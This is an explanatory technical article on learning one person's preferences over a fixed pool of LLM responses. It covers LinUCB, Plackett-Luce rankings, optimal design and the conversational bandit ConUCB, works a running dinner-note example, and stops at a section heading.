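# Learning one person's preferences over a fixed set of LLM responses: conversational bandits, clarifying questions and one-shot ranking

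## The problem: finding the response one person prefers

A large language model (LLM) can write many different responses to one prompt. Some are short and plain, others are long or full of jokes, and readers differ over which they like. Developers usually collect judgements from many people, fit a single reward function to all of them and train the model to score well on it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explains that the resulting model reflects the preferences of a population. A given reader may want something quite different.

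Another approach leaves the model unchanged and searches a finite set of its responses, the candidate pool, for the one a particular person prefers. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, used pools of 20 texts or 40 images. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection*, generated 510 responses from combinations of 13 style words such as "humorous" and "helpful", and drew pools of 40 or 50 from them. Few people want to read 40 versions of the same answer, so the system has to predict the person's preferences across the pool from a handful of reactions. Even if its predictions are perfect, it can only return the best response in the pool.

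### Responses as vectors, taste as weights

To apply what it learns about one response to others, the system needs to describe what responses have in common. It does this with a feature vector, a list of d numbers for each response. The numbers usually come from a text embedding, a program that converts passages into lists of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. Dai and colleagues used embeddings from Google and OpenAI, and Pădurean and colleagues described most of their texts with 64 numbers each.

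The person's taste is a vector of the same length, the preference vector θ*, which the system does not know. It holds one weight for each feature. The person's reaction r to a response with feature vector x then follows the linear model

r = x·θ* + noise,

where x·θ* is the inner product: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. This sum is the response's value to the person. The noise covers everything that makes someone react differently to the same text on different days.

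For example, someone asks a model for a note declining a dinner invitation, and the pool holds four drafts. Each draft has two features, brevity and humour, where zero is average and negative numbers are below average. This person likes both but likes brevity somewhat more, so θ* = (0.8, 0.6).

| Response | Brevity, humour | Value to the person | Lost by showing it instead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
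| A, very short and plain | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B, short and fairly funny | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0 |
| C, average length, very funny | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D, long and funny | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1.0 |

D has more humour than B, but its length cancels the benefit exactly: −0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

The linear form is a strong assumption. If the weight on humour is positive, a funnier draft of the same length is always better, so the model can't represent a taste for "a little humour but not too much" unless another feature encodes it. The experiments of Dai and colleagues don't test this assumption, because they simulated users by computing each reaction from the cosine similarity between a preference vector and a response's vector, which equals the inner product when both vectors have length 1.

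### Regret

Choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value is a multi-armed bandit problem. The options are called arms, and here they are the candidate responses. In each round, the system shows one response and observes a reaction to that response only. It has to balance exploitation, showing the response that looks best so far, against exploration, showing a less promising one to learn more. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists personalisation among the parts of LLM systems that bandit algorithms can help with.

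Regret measures the price of learning. It is the total value lost over T rounds by showing responses other than the best one:

R(T) = Σ (x_best·θ* − x_t·θ*), summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

where x_t is the feature vector of the response shown in round t. A system that shows D, then A, then B from that point on has a regret of 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the total never grows again. A system that settles on A loses only 0.2 each time but goes on losing it, and after six further rounds it has done just as badly. Regret depends on true values, so only someone who knows θ* can compute it. Researchers who simulate the person can; a deployed system cannot.

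### Estimating the preference vector

The system estimates θ* by least squares: it looks for the weights that best reproduce the reactions so far. With few reactions many weight vectors fit equally well, so the usual method, ridge regression, adds a small penalty on long vectors. The solution has a closed form, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, made the basis of their analysis:

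θ̂ = V⁻¹b, with V = λI + Σ x xᵀ and b = Σ r x.

Both sums run over the responses shown so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum Σ x xᵀ is the information matrix. Each term x xᵀ is the outer product of a shown response's feature vector with itself. It adds information along that vector's direction and none at right angles to it.

Take λ = 1 and suppose the system first shows A, and the person reacts with exactly 0.8, no noise. The information matrix has a 1 in the brevity position and zeros everywhere else. Adding λI gives V = diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and b = 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0). Hence

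θ̂ = (0.8/2, 0/1) = (0.4, 0).

The estimated brevity weight is half its true size because the penalty pulls it towards zero. Showing A more times would gradually correct that, but the humour weight would stay at zero. A has only average humour, so reactions to it provide no information about the humour weight.

The system also needs to know how wrong θ̂ might be. Its confidence region is the set of all weight vectors θ with

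(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β,

an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. It is narrow in the directions that the information matrix covers well. After the single showing of A, with β = 1, it reaches 0.71 to either side of the estimate along brevity and 1 along humour, and the true vector (0.8, 0.6) lies inside. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derived a value of β for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the region contains θ* in every round at once. It rises with the noise and the number of features, and only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

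### The upper-confidence-bound rule

LinUCB turns this region into a rule for choosing. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced the algorithm for the news module on Yahoo's front page, where it raised clicks by 12.5% over a bandit that ignored features. Their basic version keeps a separate weight vector for every article. For one person and a fixed pool the useful form has a single shared θ*, because then a reaction to A also says something about B. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational Contextual Bandit*, state LinUCB in this shared form. In each round the system shows the response with the highest score

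x·θ̂ + α √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The first term is the estimated value. The square root measures how uncertain that estimate is, and α (the square root of β above) sets how much uncertainty counts in a response's favour. The score is therefore the highest value the response could have for any weight vector in the confidence region. A response earns its showing either by looking good or by being poorly understood. Here are the scores after the one reaction to A:

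| Response | Estimated value | Uncertainty | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.81 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.82 | **1.14** | 1.97 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| D | −0.24 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 1.57 |

With α = 0 the system would keep showing A, losing 0.2 in every later round. With α = 1 it shows B next. If the person's reaction to B is 1.0, the new estimate is about (0.56, 0.24), and B now has the highest estimated value as well. With α = 2 the system shows C next, the response with the most uncertain estimate. Li and colleagues give a formula for α that yields about 2.4 at 95% confidence, but they note that this may be too cautious in practice and that a tuned value can do better.

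Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that this kind of rule's regret grows no faster than about d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) improved this to about √(dT) for a finite set of options, using an algorithm of the LinUCB type, and showed that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

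These bounds describe long-run performance. With 64 features, the d√T bound limits the average loss per round to 64/√T, again leaving out constants and logarithms. If values lie between −1 and 1, no single showing can lose more than 2, and 64/√T drops below 2 only after 1,024 rounds. The bound is therefore uninformative for the first dozen reactions.

### When the person compares instead of scoring

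The linear model supposes that people can put a number on a response. Many would find it easier to say which of two they prefer, and the standard description of such answers is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount in their survey. Combined with linear values, as Pădurean and colleagues use it, the model reads

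P(person prefers x to x′) = σ(θ*·(x − x′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in value into a probability, which is one half when the two values are equal and close to 1 when the first is far higher. Population-level reward functions for LLMs are commonly based on the same formula.

In the example, B beats A by 0.2, so the person picks B over A with probability σ(0.2), or 55%, and B over D with probability 73%. These choices are very erratic because θ* is short. Multiplying θ* by ten, to (8, 6), keeps the four drafts in the same order but raises the chance of picking B over A to 88%. The length of θ* depends on the units of the scale when the person gives scores, but with comparisons it measures how consistently the person chooses, and so how far the system can trust one answer.

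Because the formula uses only differences between values, adding the same amount to every response's value doesn't change the probabilities. Comparisons can therefore show that B is better than A, but not that the whole pool is poor. The model also rules out circular tastes, in which someone tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues describe this restriction by counting how many numbers can vary freely. Four responses form six pairs, whose probabilities could in principle all vary independently, but the Bradley-Terry model determines all six from three numbers. If the values are linear in two features, it determines them from two.

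### Low regret, or a quick answer

Regret is the right measure if every response shown matters to the person, but often only the final one does. Someone who answers five questions about drafts of a note cares about the note they end up with, and reading a draft takes a few seconds whether it is good or bad. The goal is then to identify the best response reliably with as few questions as possible, which is usually called *best-arm identification*. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) gives the common formal version, which requires the returned arm to be the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

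*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts medical trials with cosmetics testing. In a trial on seriously ill patients, each wrong treatment does harm, so the total loss, or cumulative regret, matters. A cosmetics firm testing skin creams cares only about the formula it finally sells, and the loss from that final choice is called simple regret. The paper proves that the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be. An algorithm with the best possible cumulative regret tries inferior arms so rarely that its simple regret shrinks only polynomially with the number of rounds n, whereas trying all arms equally often makes it shrink exponentially.

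But their theorem applies to arms with no shared features and a large n. For small or moderate n, they found that algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can also give the better final recommendation. The theorem therefore isn't a reason to avoid LinUCB when there are only ten questions to ask.

Shared features also affect when the system can stop, as *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) showed. Each response is best for a certain set of weight vectors, which forms a cone with its tip at zero. Draft B is best for anyone whose weight on brevity is positive and whose weight on humour is between a third of and twice their weight on brevity. The system can stop as soon as its confidence region fits inside one such cone, so it doesn't have to estimate the true ratio, 0.75, exactly.

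So the useful responses to show are those that help determine which cone θ* is in, even if they aren't good ones. Suppose the system has shown A once and has to find out whether B is better, which depends mostly on the humour weight. With V = diag(2, 1), the squared uncertainty about the difference between B and A is 0.38. Showing A again would reduce it to 0.37, B to 0.33, D to 0.22 and C to 0.20. D is worth nothing to this person, so an algorithm that minimises regret would tend to avoid it, even though showing D reduces the uncertainty more than showing A or B. In a simulation by Soare and colleagues, the most informative arm also had a value of zero.

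In work on choosing LLM responses, Dai and colleagues minimise regret over many rounds, while Pădurean and colleagues try to identify the best response with few questions. Minimising regret makes most sense for someone who keeps returning with new prompts, because what the system learns about θ* carries over from one pool to the next. For a single pool and a single note, identifying the best response is closer to what the person wants.

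### Three ways of asking

Whatever its goal, the system can collect evidence in several ways. It can show the whole pool and ask for a one-shot ranking, which is a single ordering with no follow-up. It can then estimate θ* from that ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full orderings. The system can also ask about an attribute that several responses share, for example with the question "Do you like humorous notes?" Zhang and colleagues call such an attribute a key-term. A bandit algorithm that learns from answers about key-terms as well as from reactions to responses is a conversational bandit. Finally, the system can ask for adaptive comparisons, showing two responses at a time and choosing each pair based on earlier answers.

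## The case for a single ranking

Someone who has read all four drafts of the note can put them in order, and the draft at the top is the one to send. The system needs no feature vectors and no estimate of θ*. The person's taste doesn't have to be linear either, so someone who wants a little humour but not too much can rank the drafts as easily as anyone else.

Asking for only one ranking also has practical advantages. No algorithm has to run while the person waits, so there is no α to tune. The developer can store the ranking and analyse it again later with a better embedding. The person also judges each draft knowing the alternatives, whereas someone who scores A first doesn't yet know how funny C is. Some indirect evidence suggests that this helps, though it comes from LLMs and people may behave differently. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) found that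 LLMs labelling search results agreed better with human labels when they saw the whole list of documents than when they saw one at a time.

All this works best for a short list. A person will rank only a few responses from a pool of 40, and the system then has to predict how they would rank the rest. Reusing the ranking for the next prompt also requires prediction. In both cases the system needs an estimate of θ*, which requires a model of how rankings arise.

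### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best response from the whole list, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and so on. With linear values, the probability of ranking x₁ first, x₂ second and so on down to x_K is

P(x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ x_K) = ∏ exp(x_i·θ*) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(x_j·θ*), multiplied over i = 1 to K.

For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry model. The four drafts have values 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0, so the ranking B, A, C, D works out as follows:

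| Pick | Chosen from | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, B, C, D | 2.72 / (2.23 + 2.72 + 1.82 + 1) | 0.35 |
| A | A, C, D | 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.82 + 1) | 0.44 |
| C | C, D | 1.82 / (1.82 + 1) | 0.65 |

The product is 10%, so this erratic person gives the correct order only 10% of the time. It is the most likely of the 24 possible orders, and random shuffling would produce it 4% of the time. The person puts B on top 35% of the time. If θ* is ten times as long, the probabilities rise to 76% for the whole order and 87% for B on top. A ranking therefore identifies the best response reliably only if the person chooses consistently.

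A ranking, like a comparison, depends only on differences between values, so it can't show that the whole pool is poor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that listwise models learn an absolute scale of reward, but a Plackett-Luce model can't learn one.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. The ranking B, A, C, D contains six: B above A, B above C, B above D, A above C, A above D and C above D. These six pairs are not independent answers, even though each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

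The six comparisons are not independent, though. Six separate answers have 64 possible combinations, and only 24 of those are orderings. A ranking that puts B above A and A above C must also put B above C, whereas the same person asked separately would pick B over C only 60% of the time. Multiplying the six Bradley-Terry probabilities gives 5.9% instead of 10%, because part of the probability goes to the other 40 combinations, which are circular and can't occur in a ranking.

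Pairs that include the same response also share noise. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) describes an equivalent version of the model in which each response gets its value plus one random amount, and the highest total wins. If the reader happens to like A more than usual today, the same random amount raises A's total against B, C and D.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared two estimates of θ*. One maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of whole rankings, and the other splits each ranking into pairs and maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the pairs. They proved that both estimates converge to θ* as the number of rankings n grows, but that the Plackett-Luce estimate has the smaller variance when n is large. In their simulation, which used three features,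 between 10 and 500 rankings, and lists of four or nine items, the Plackett-Luce estimate had the lower error, and the gap was wider for lists of nine.

Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error for a finite number of rankings shrinks as √((d + log(1/δ))/n) for the split pairs. The bound for whole rankings has an extra factor of K⁴ under the root, which would make it much worse for long lists. They think their analysis is loose here, and the simulation supports them.

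These results don't help much with a single ranking. With n = 1 and 64 features, the square root is about 8 before any constants, which is far too large to be useful. A more basic problem is that the likelihood has no maximum, because any weight vector that reproduces the person's order fits better when it is longer. For example, the probability of B, A, C, D rises from 10% to 76% as θ grows from (0.8, 0.6) to (8, 6), and it approaches 100% as θ grows further in that direction. The estimator therefore needs a cap on the length of θ, as Zhu and colleagues assume, or a penalty like the one in ridge regression.

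The penalty can make the fitted values contradict the ranking. Fitting θ to the order B, A, C, D with a penalty of ½‖θ‖² gives about (0.87, −0.11). The fitted value of A is 0.87 and that of B is only 0.63, so the system would send A to someone who ranked B first. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, B has the highest fitted value. Among responses the person has ranked, it is safer to send the top one without using θ*.

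For responses that the person hasn't ranked, Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism. LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty because it can use what it learns from a bad choice in the next round. A one-shot ranking has no next round, so the system should subtract the uncertainty from each response's estimated value and return the response with the highest result. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which choosing by the estimate alone loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data there is, while the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks as 1/√n with n data points.

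### The favourite alone, or the order below it too

In a simpler version of the ranking task, the person picks only their favourite. Saha and Gopalan studied how much is lost by not asking for a ranking. In their setting, an algorithm repeatedly shows k of n arms, which share no features, and the answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a near-best arm, meaning one that beats the true best with probability above ½ − ε.

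If the person names only the winner, then in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of

(n/ε²) ln(1/δ)

rounds. The size of the list doesn't appear in this expression, so lists of ten are no better than pairs. If the person ranks their top m, the number falls to

(n/(mε²)) ln(1/δ).

Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that achieve both rates up to logarithmic factors. For n = 40, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants, learning takes about 12,000 rounds if the person names only the winner in each round and about 3,000 if they rank the top four.

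Larger lists don't help when the person names only the winner, because the benefit of comparing more arms at once is offset by the best arm winning less often. Suppose the best arm beats each of the others 60% of the time. In a list of ten it comes first only 14% of the time, against 9.5% for each rival, so each answer does little to separate it from the rest. Saha and Gopalan also give a heuristic explanation based on information. Naming one winner out of k conveys at most about ln k units, which grows slowly with k, while ranking the top m conveys about m times as much. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) uses the same top-m model for people who rank attributes instead of responses.

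Nobody will answer 3,000 questions about a dinner invitation, but the bounds describe the worst case, in which all the arms are nearly equal and a reaction to one reveals nothing about the others. The algorithms that match them also repeat lists many times. In practice, once someone has read a list, it is useful to ask them to order their top few responses instead of only naming a favourite, because most of the effort has gone into the reading and the order adds information.

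Longer lists also help in the linear setting, where options are described by features. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees for rankings with features failed to improve with longer lists and sometimes got worse, as with the K⁴ above. For their own algorithm, the gap between the chosen and the best option after T lists of K items is at most about d/√(KT), so going from pairs to lists of eight halves the bound. However, the algorithm picks each list based on its current uncertainty, so it can't rely on a single question.

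### Choosing in advance what to rank

A person who won't rank 40 responses may still rank a few lists of three or four. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, can select those lists before the person has answered anything. Each ranked list S adds to the information matrix the outer products of the differences between its responses:

M_S = Σ (x_j − x_k)(x_j − x_k)ᵀ, summed over all pairs j, k in S.

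A *D-optimal design* divides the rankings among the lists so that the determinant of the total is as large as possible. If π(S) is the share that goes to list S, it maximises

log det Σ π(S) M_S.

A larger determinant means a smaller confidence region. The exact information in a ranking depends on θ*, which is still unknown, so the method uses a lower bound that doesn't involve θ* and can be calculated before the person ranks anything.

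In the running example, suppose the person will rank three of the four drafts once. The determinant of M_S is 1.92 for {A, B, D} and for {A, C, D}, but only 0.48 for {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. With two features, the determinant grows with the area of the triangle that the three drafts form when plotted by brevity and humour, so drafts far apart are the most useful. But {A, C, D} leaves out B, the person's favourite. After that ranking, the system can return B only by estimating θ*, so the simplest argument for ranking, that the system can return the winner without an estimate, no longer applies.

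*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for a collection of questions, each with a list of K candidate answers. Its algorithm, Dope, decides which questions to put to people and how often. People can respond by scoring every answer in a list, called absolute feedback, or by ranking the answers. For scores, M_S uses the feature vectors instead of their differences. The paper proves that the D-optimal shares also minimise the largest prediction uncertainty over all lists (the G-optimal criterion). It also proves that with d features, at most d(d+1)/2 lists are necessary, which is three lists for two features and 2,080 for 64.

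The measure of success is *ranking loss*, the number of pairs the system puts in the wrong order. For scores, a pair whose values differ by Δ contributes at most 2 exp(−Δ²n/8d) to the expected loss after n lists, where d is the number of features. The bound for rankings also falls exponentially with n, but more slowly as K grows. These bounds are conservative. With two features, it takes nearly 1,500 scored lists to bring the bound for A and B, whose values differ by 0.2, below 5%.

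In simulations, Dope did much better than that. The table shows how many rankings it needed to match the lowest ranking loss of its closest competitors, including random selection and an earlier algorithm based on pairs.

| Data | Lists available | Features | Competitors | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 lists of 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar, answers from several LLMs | 2,000 lists of 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
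| Anthropic's preference data | 2,000 pairs | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Mukherjee and colleagues generated the rankings with a Plackett-Luce model, which they fitted to the datasets' own preferences for the two real collections. So the experiments show that the choice of lists matters if people follow that model, but they don't test whether people do. The budgets also suit a team of labellers better than one person, since ranking 150 lists of five means reading 750 answers.

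Dope needs to be given the lists, but with a single pool of responses the system has to form them itself. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparing Few to Rank Many* that 100 responses contain about 17 trillion possible lists of ten. They solve the design problem with the Frank-Wolfe method, which repeatedly finds the list whose pairs are most uncertain under the current design and moves some of the shares to that list. There are too many lists to search them all at each step, so their version, DopeWolfe, searches a fresh random sample, up to 100,000 lists in one experiment. They proved that it still converges to the best design.

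Thekumparampil and colleagues tested DopeWolfe on two search collections with 100 candidate answers per question and on 30,000 questions from Nectar. With simulated rankings of two or three items, it had a lower ranking loss than random selection and two clustering methods, and lists of three worked better than pairs for the same number of rankings. DopeWolfe also beat random selection when they used the real relevance rankings that came with the two search collections, and longer lists again helped. But relevance to a search query is closer to a shared standard than to one reader's taste.

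The advance computation is also slow. For 100 answers and lists of three, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a large server, although about 100 steps, or just under three minutes, usually gave similar results. That is acceptable for a fixed collection that many people will rank, but it is a long wait for someone whose answers the model has just written. A smaller pool of answers should take less time.

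### Rankings in LLM training

Developers have collected rankings on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on many people's judgements. In the best-known case, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on the pairs, the method that Zhu and colleagues later showed to be sound but wasteful.

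Other projects asked people for one comparison at a time. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) gives Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the Chatbot Arena website as examples. The Nectar dataset has longer rankings, of seven responses to each prompt, but GPT-4 produced them.

Both practices continue. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes rankings as richer than comparisons but more burdensome for annotators, and presents fitting a Plackett-Luce model and splitting rankings into pairs as the two standard ways to use them. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model ranks segments of robot behaviour. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compare two LLM responses at a time and mark how much better one is than the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that listwise rewards suit GRPO, a training method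 that generates several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another.

The guide also argues that ranking five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs. That may be true, but using all ten pairs as the baseline overstates the advantage of ranking, because seven well-chosen pairwise comparisons are always enough to sort five responses.

### How long a list can people rank?

Zhu and colleagues limit their theory to short lists because people can hold only a few items in mind, and they cite advice to ask for preferences over at most seven options. Pools of 20 or 40 responses are much larger than that.

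People are inconsistent even when comparing only two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

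The Plackett-Luce model shows what such noise does to a list. If the two sessions are independent, and setting aside answers of "about the same", then 68% agreement is what one would expect from people who pick the response they really prefer 80% of the time. Suppose one response beats each of the others at that rate, and the others are equally good. The person then puts it first with these probabilities:

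| Length of list | Best response comes first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 7 | 40% |
| 20 | 17% |

The calculation assumes that long lists don't tire or confuse the reader, so results for real lists of 20 could well be worse. The top response in a long ranking is therefore weak evidence of which response is best. The ranking still narrows the choices, since the best of seven responses lands in the top three 83% of the time.

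Models have also ranked responses inconsistently. Devine had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling them each time. Only 8.4% of the top responses came top in all five rankings, and 20.2% of the bottom ones came bottom every time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its errors needn't resemble a person's. But the repeats were useful, because training on the most consistently ranked half of the prompts did at least as well as training on all of them in five of six languages. A one-shot ranking has no repeats, so the system can't check whether the person would put the same response first again.

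Comparing responses in pairs doesn't make people more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators struggled to keep their preferences stable and free of circles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) when they judged complex, high-quality responses. Separate comparisons would expose a circle, but a ranking would hide it because the person has to put the responses in a single order.

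A person can also build a long ranking by comparing two responses at a time. *Listwise Reward Estimation*, a method for reinforcement learning from preferences, inserts each new item into a sorted list by binary search. The person compares it with the middle item, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Sorting 20 responses this way takes at most 69 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. The procedure needs no feature vectors and no estimate of θ*, but each question depends on the previous answer, and 69 questions are a lot to ask about one note.

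## The case for asking about attributes

Sorting a pool by comparisons takes many questions, partly because each one covers only two drafts, whereas a question like "Do you like humorous notes?" covers every humorous draft. Zhang and colleagues designed the first conversational bandit, ConUCB, around such questions and give two reasons for asking them.

The first reason to ask about attributes is that one answer gives information about many items. Suppose a news app is trying to learn whether a reader likes basketball. Articles about NBA games and articles about basketball shoes can have very different feature vectors, so an algorithm that learns only from clicks may have to show many of both. Asking the reader about "basketball" gives it information about all of these articles at once.

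The second is that a reaction doesn't reveal the reason for it. Someone who reads about a game featuring LeBron James may be a fan of his, or may just want the score. Likewise, if the person's reaction to dinner note B is 1.0, the weights (1.25, 0) and (0, 1.67) explain it equally well. The first describes someone who cares only about brevity and should get A, and the second describes someone who cares only about humour and should get C. The system could show A and C to find out which is right, but asking about humour is quicker.

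### Turning an attribute into a vector

To learn from the answer, the system needs a feature vector for the attribute. ConUCB starts with a weighted graph that links each key-term to the arms it describes. Each arm's weights add up to 1. The key-term's vector is the weighted average of its arms' vectors:

x̃_k = Σ w_{a,k} x_a / Σ w_{a,k}, summed over arms a,

where w_{a,k} is the weight between arm a and key-term k.

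In the running example, let "short" describe A and B, and let "funny" describe B, C and D. B has two key-terms and gives each a weight of ½. The other drafts have one key-term each, with a weight of 1. This gives

- "short" = (A + ½B)/1.5 = (0.93, 0.20)
- "funny" = (½B + C + D)/2.5 = (−0.08, 0.84).

ConUCB assumes that the person's answer is x̃_k·θ*, the average value of the drafts that the key-term describes, plus noise. For this person the expected answers are 0.87 for "short" and 0.44 for "funny". If people can only answer yes or no, then under this model the chance of a yes equals the chance of liking a random draft that the key-term describes.

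So an answer about "funny" has the same effect as a reaction to an imaginary draft with the features (−0.08, 0.84). This weakens the first reason for asking, because when all arms share one θ*, a reaction to a single draft already gives information about all the others. Averaging different vectors also produces a shorter vector, which adds less to the information matrix. If the noise is the same, showing C is slightly more informative than asking about "funny", because it adds 1 to the information about the humour weight, while the question adds 0.71.

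Questions can still be better in practice. Answering one takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading a bad draft. People may also answer more consistently about an attribute than about a single text, though that has to be measured. In a news app, where only some articles are available at any time, a question can cover a direction that no available article covers.

### How ConUCB learns from the answers

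ConUCB estimates the preference vector in two linked steps. It first fits a vector θ̃ to the answers about key-terms alone, by ridge regression:

θ̃ = argmin Σ (x̃_k·θ − r̃_k)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where r̃_k is the answer about key-term k. It then fits θ̂ to the reactions to arms, with a penalty for moving away from θ̃:

θ̂ = argmin η Σ (x·θ − r)² + (1 − η)‖θ − θ̃‖².

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much each of the two kinds of evidence counts. The penalty now pulls the weights towards what the person said about attributes instead of towards zero.

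Suppose λ = 1, η = ½ and the person has reacted to A with 0.8. Without a question, the estimate θ̂ is (0.4, 0), as before, and A has the highest estimated value. If the person also rates "funny" 0.44, θ̃ is (−0.02, 0.22) and θ̂ becomes (0.39, 0.22). B now ranks highest, although the person has never seen it.

ConUCB chooses arms by an upper-confidence-bound score, with one uncertainty term for each kind of evidence:

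x·θ̂ + ηα √(xᵀM⁻¹x) + (1 − η)α̃ √(xᵀM⁻¹M̃⁻¹M⁻¹x).

Here M = (1 − η)I + ηΣ x xᵀ is computed from the reactions, and M̃ = λI + Σ x̃ x̃ᵀ is computed from the answers. The weights α and α̃ set how much each kind of uncertainty counts.

### When to ask, and what

A function b(t), fixed in advance, gives the total number of questions the system may ask by round t. In round t, the system asks b(t) − b(t−1) questions, rounded down. Zhang and colleagues require b(t) ≤ t because they think people should get fewer questions than recommendations.

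Their main experiments use b(t) = 5⌊log t⌋. With natural logarithms, this gives five questions in each of rounds 3, 8, 21, 55, 149 and 404, or 30 in the first 1,000 rounds. The schedule breaks their own rule at the start, because the person has answered ten questions by round 8. They also tried 5⌊t/50⌋, which allows 100 questions in 1,000 rounds but none before round 50. Its regret was much larger despite the extra questions. Early answers help more because they affect every later choice.

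When the schedule allows a question, ConUCB picks the key-term whose answer should most reduce the error in the estimated values of the arms now on offer. Let X be the matrix with one row for each of those arms. The rule is to choose the k that maximises

‖X M⁻¹ M̃⁻¹ x̃_k‖² / (1 + x̃_kᵀ M̃⁻¹ x̃_k).

The fraction is the amount by which asking about an attribute reduces an upper bound on the squared error, summed over the available arms. After the system has shown A once and asked no questions, the fraction is 1.1 for "short" and 3.3 for "funny", so it asks about "funny". "Funny" scores higher because showing A already gave the system information about brevity, and because three of the four drafts differ from average in humour.

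### Tests on restaurants and news

Zhang and colleagues tested ConUCB against LinUCB, which asks no questions, and against Arm-Con, which asks about extra items instead of key-terms. Arm-Con is the fairer comparison because LinUCB receives less feedback in total. They also tried three other ways to choose key-terms, including random choice.

The Yelp test used 1,998 users and 25,160 restaurants, with 1,004 categories such as "Mexican" and "Burgers" as key-terms. A preference vector fitted to each user's ratings generated both their reactions to restaurants and their answers about key-terms. In each round the algorithms chose from 50 restaurants. All the algorithms that asked about key-terms had lower regret than LinUCB and Arm-Con, and ConUCB had the lowest. The categories were also among the restaurants' features, so LinUCB's higher regret wasn't due to lacking that information.

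The second test used the reading records of 2,000 users of Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, from December 2017. The key-terms were 573 categories and 2,384 keywords. This time the reactions were real, based on whether the user had read the article. ConUCB again had the highest click rate, and Arm-Con barely beat LinUCB. Asking about random key-terms worked better than two rules based on confidence intervals, which repeatedly chose key-terms that described many articles.

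The answers on Toutiao, however, were simulated from a preference vector that the researchers fitted to each user's reading in November. The algorithms that asked questions therefore received a noisy summary of an extra month of reading, which LinUCB never saw. The test shows that such a summary helps when given as answers about key-terms, but not that the same readers would have described their taste as accurately if asked.

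### One regression instead of two

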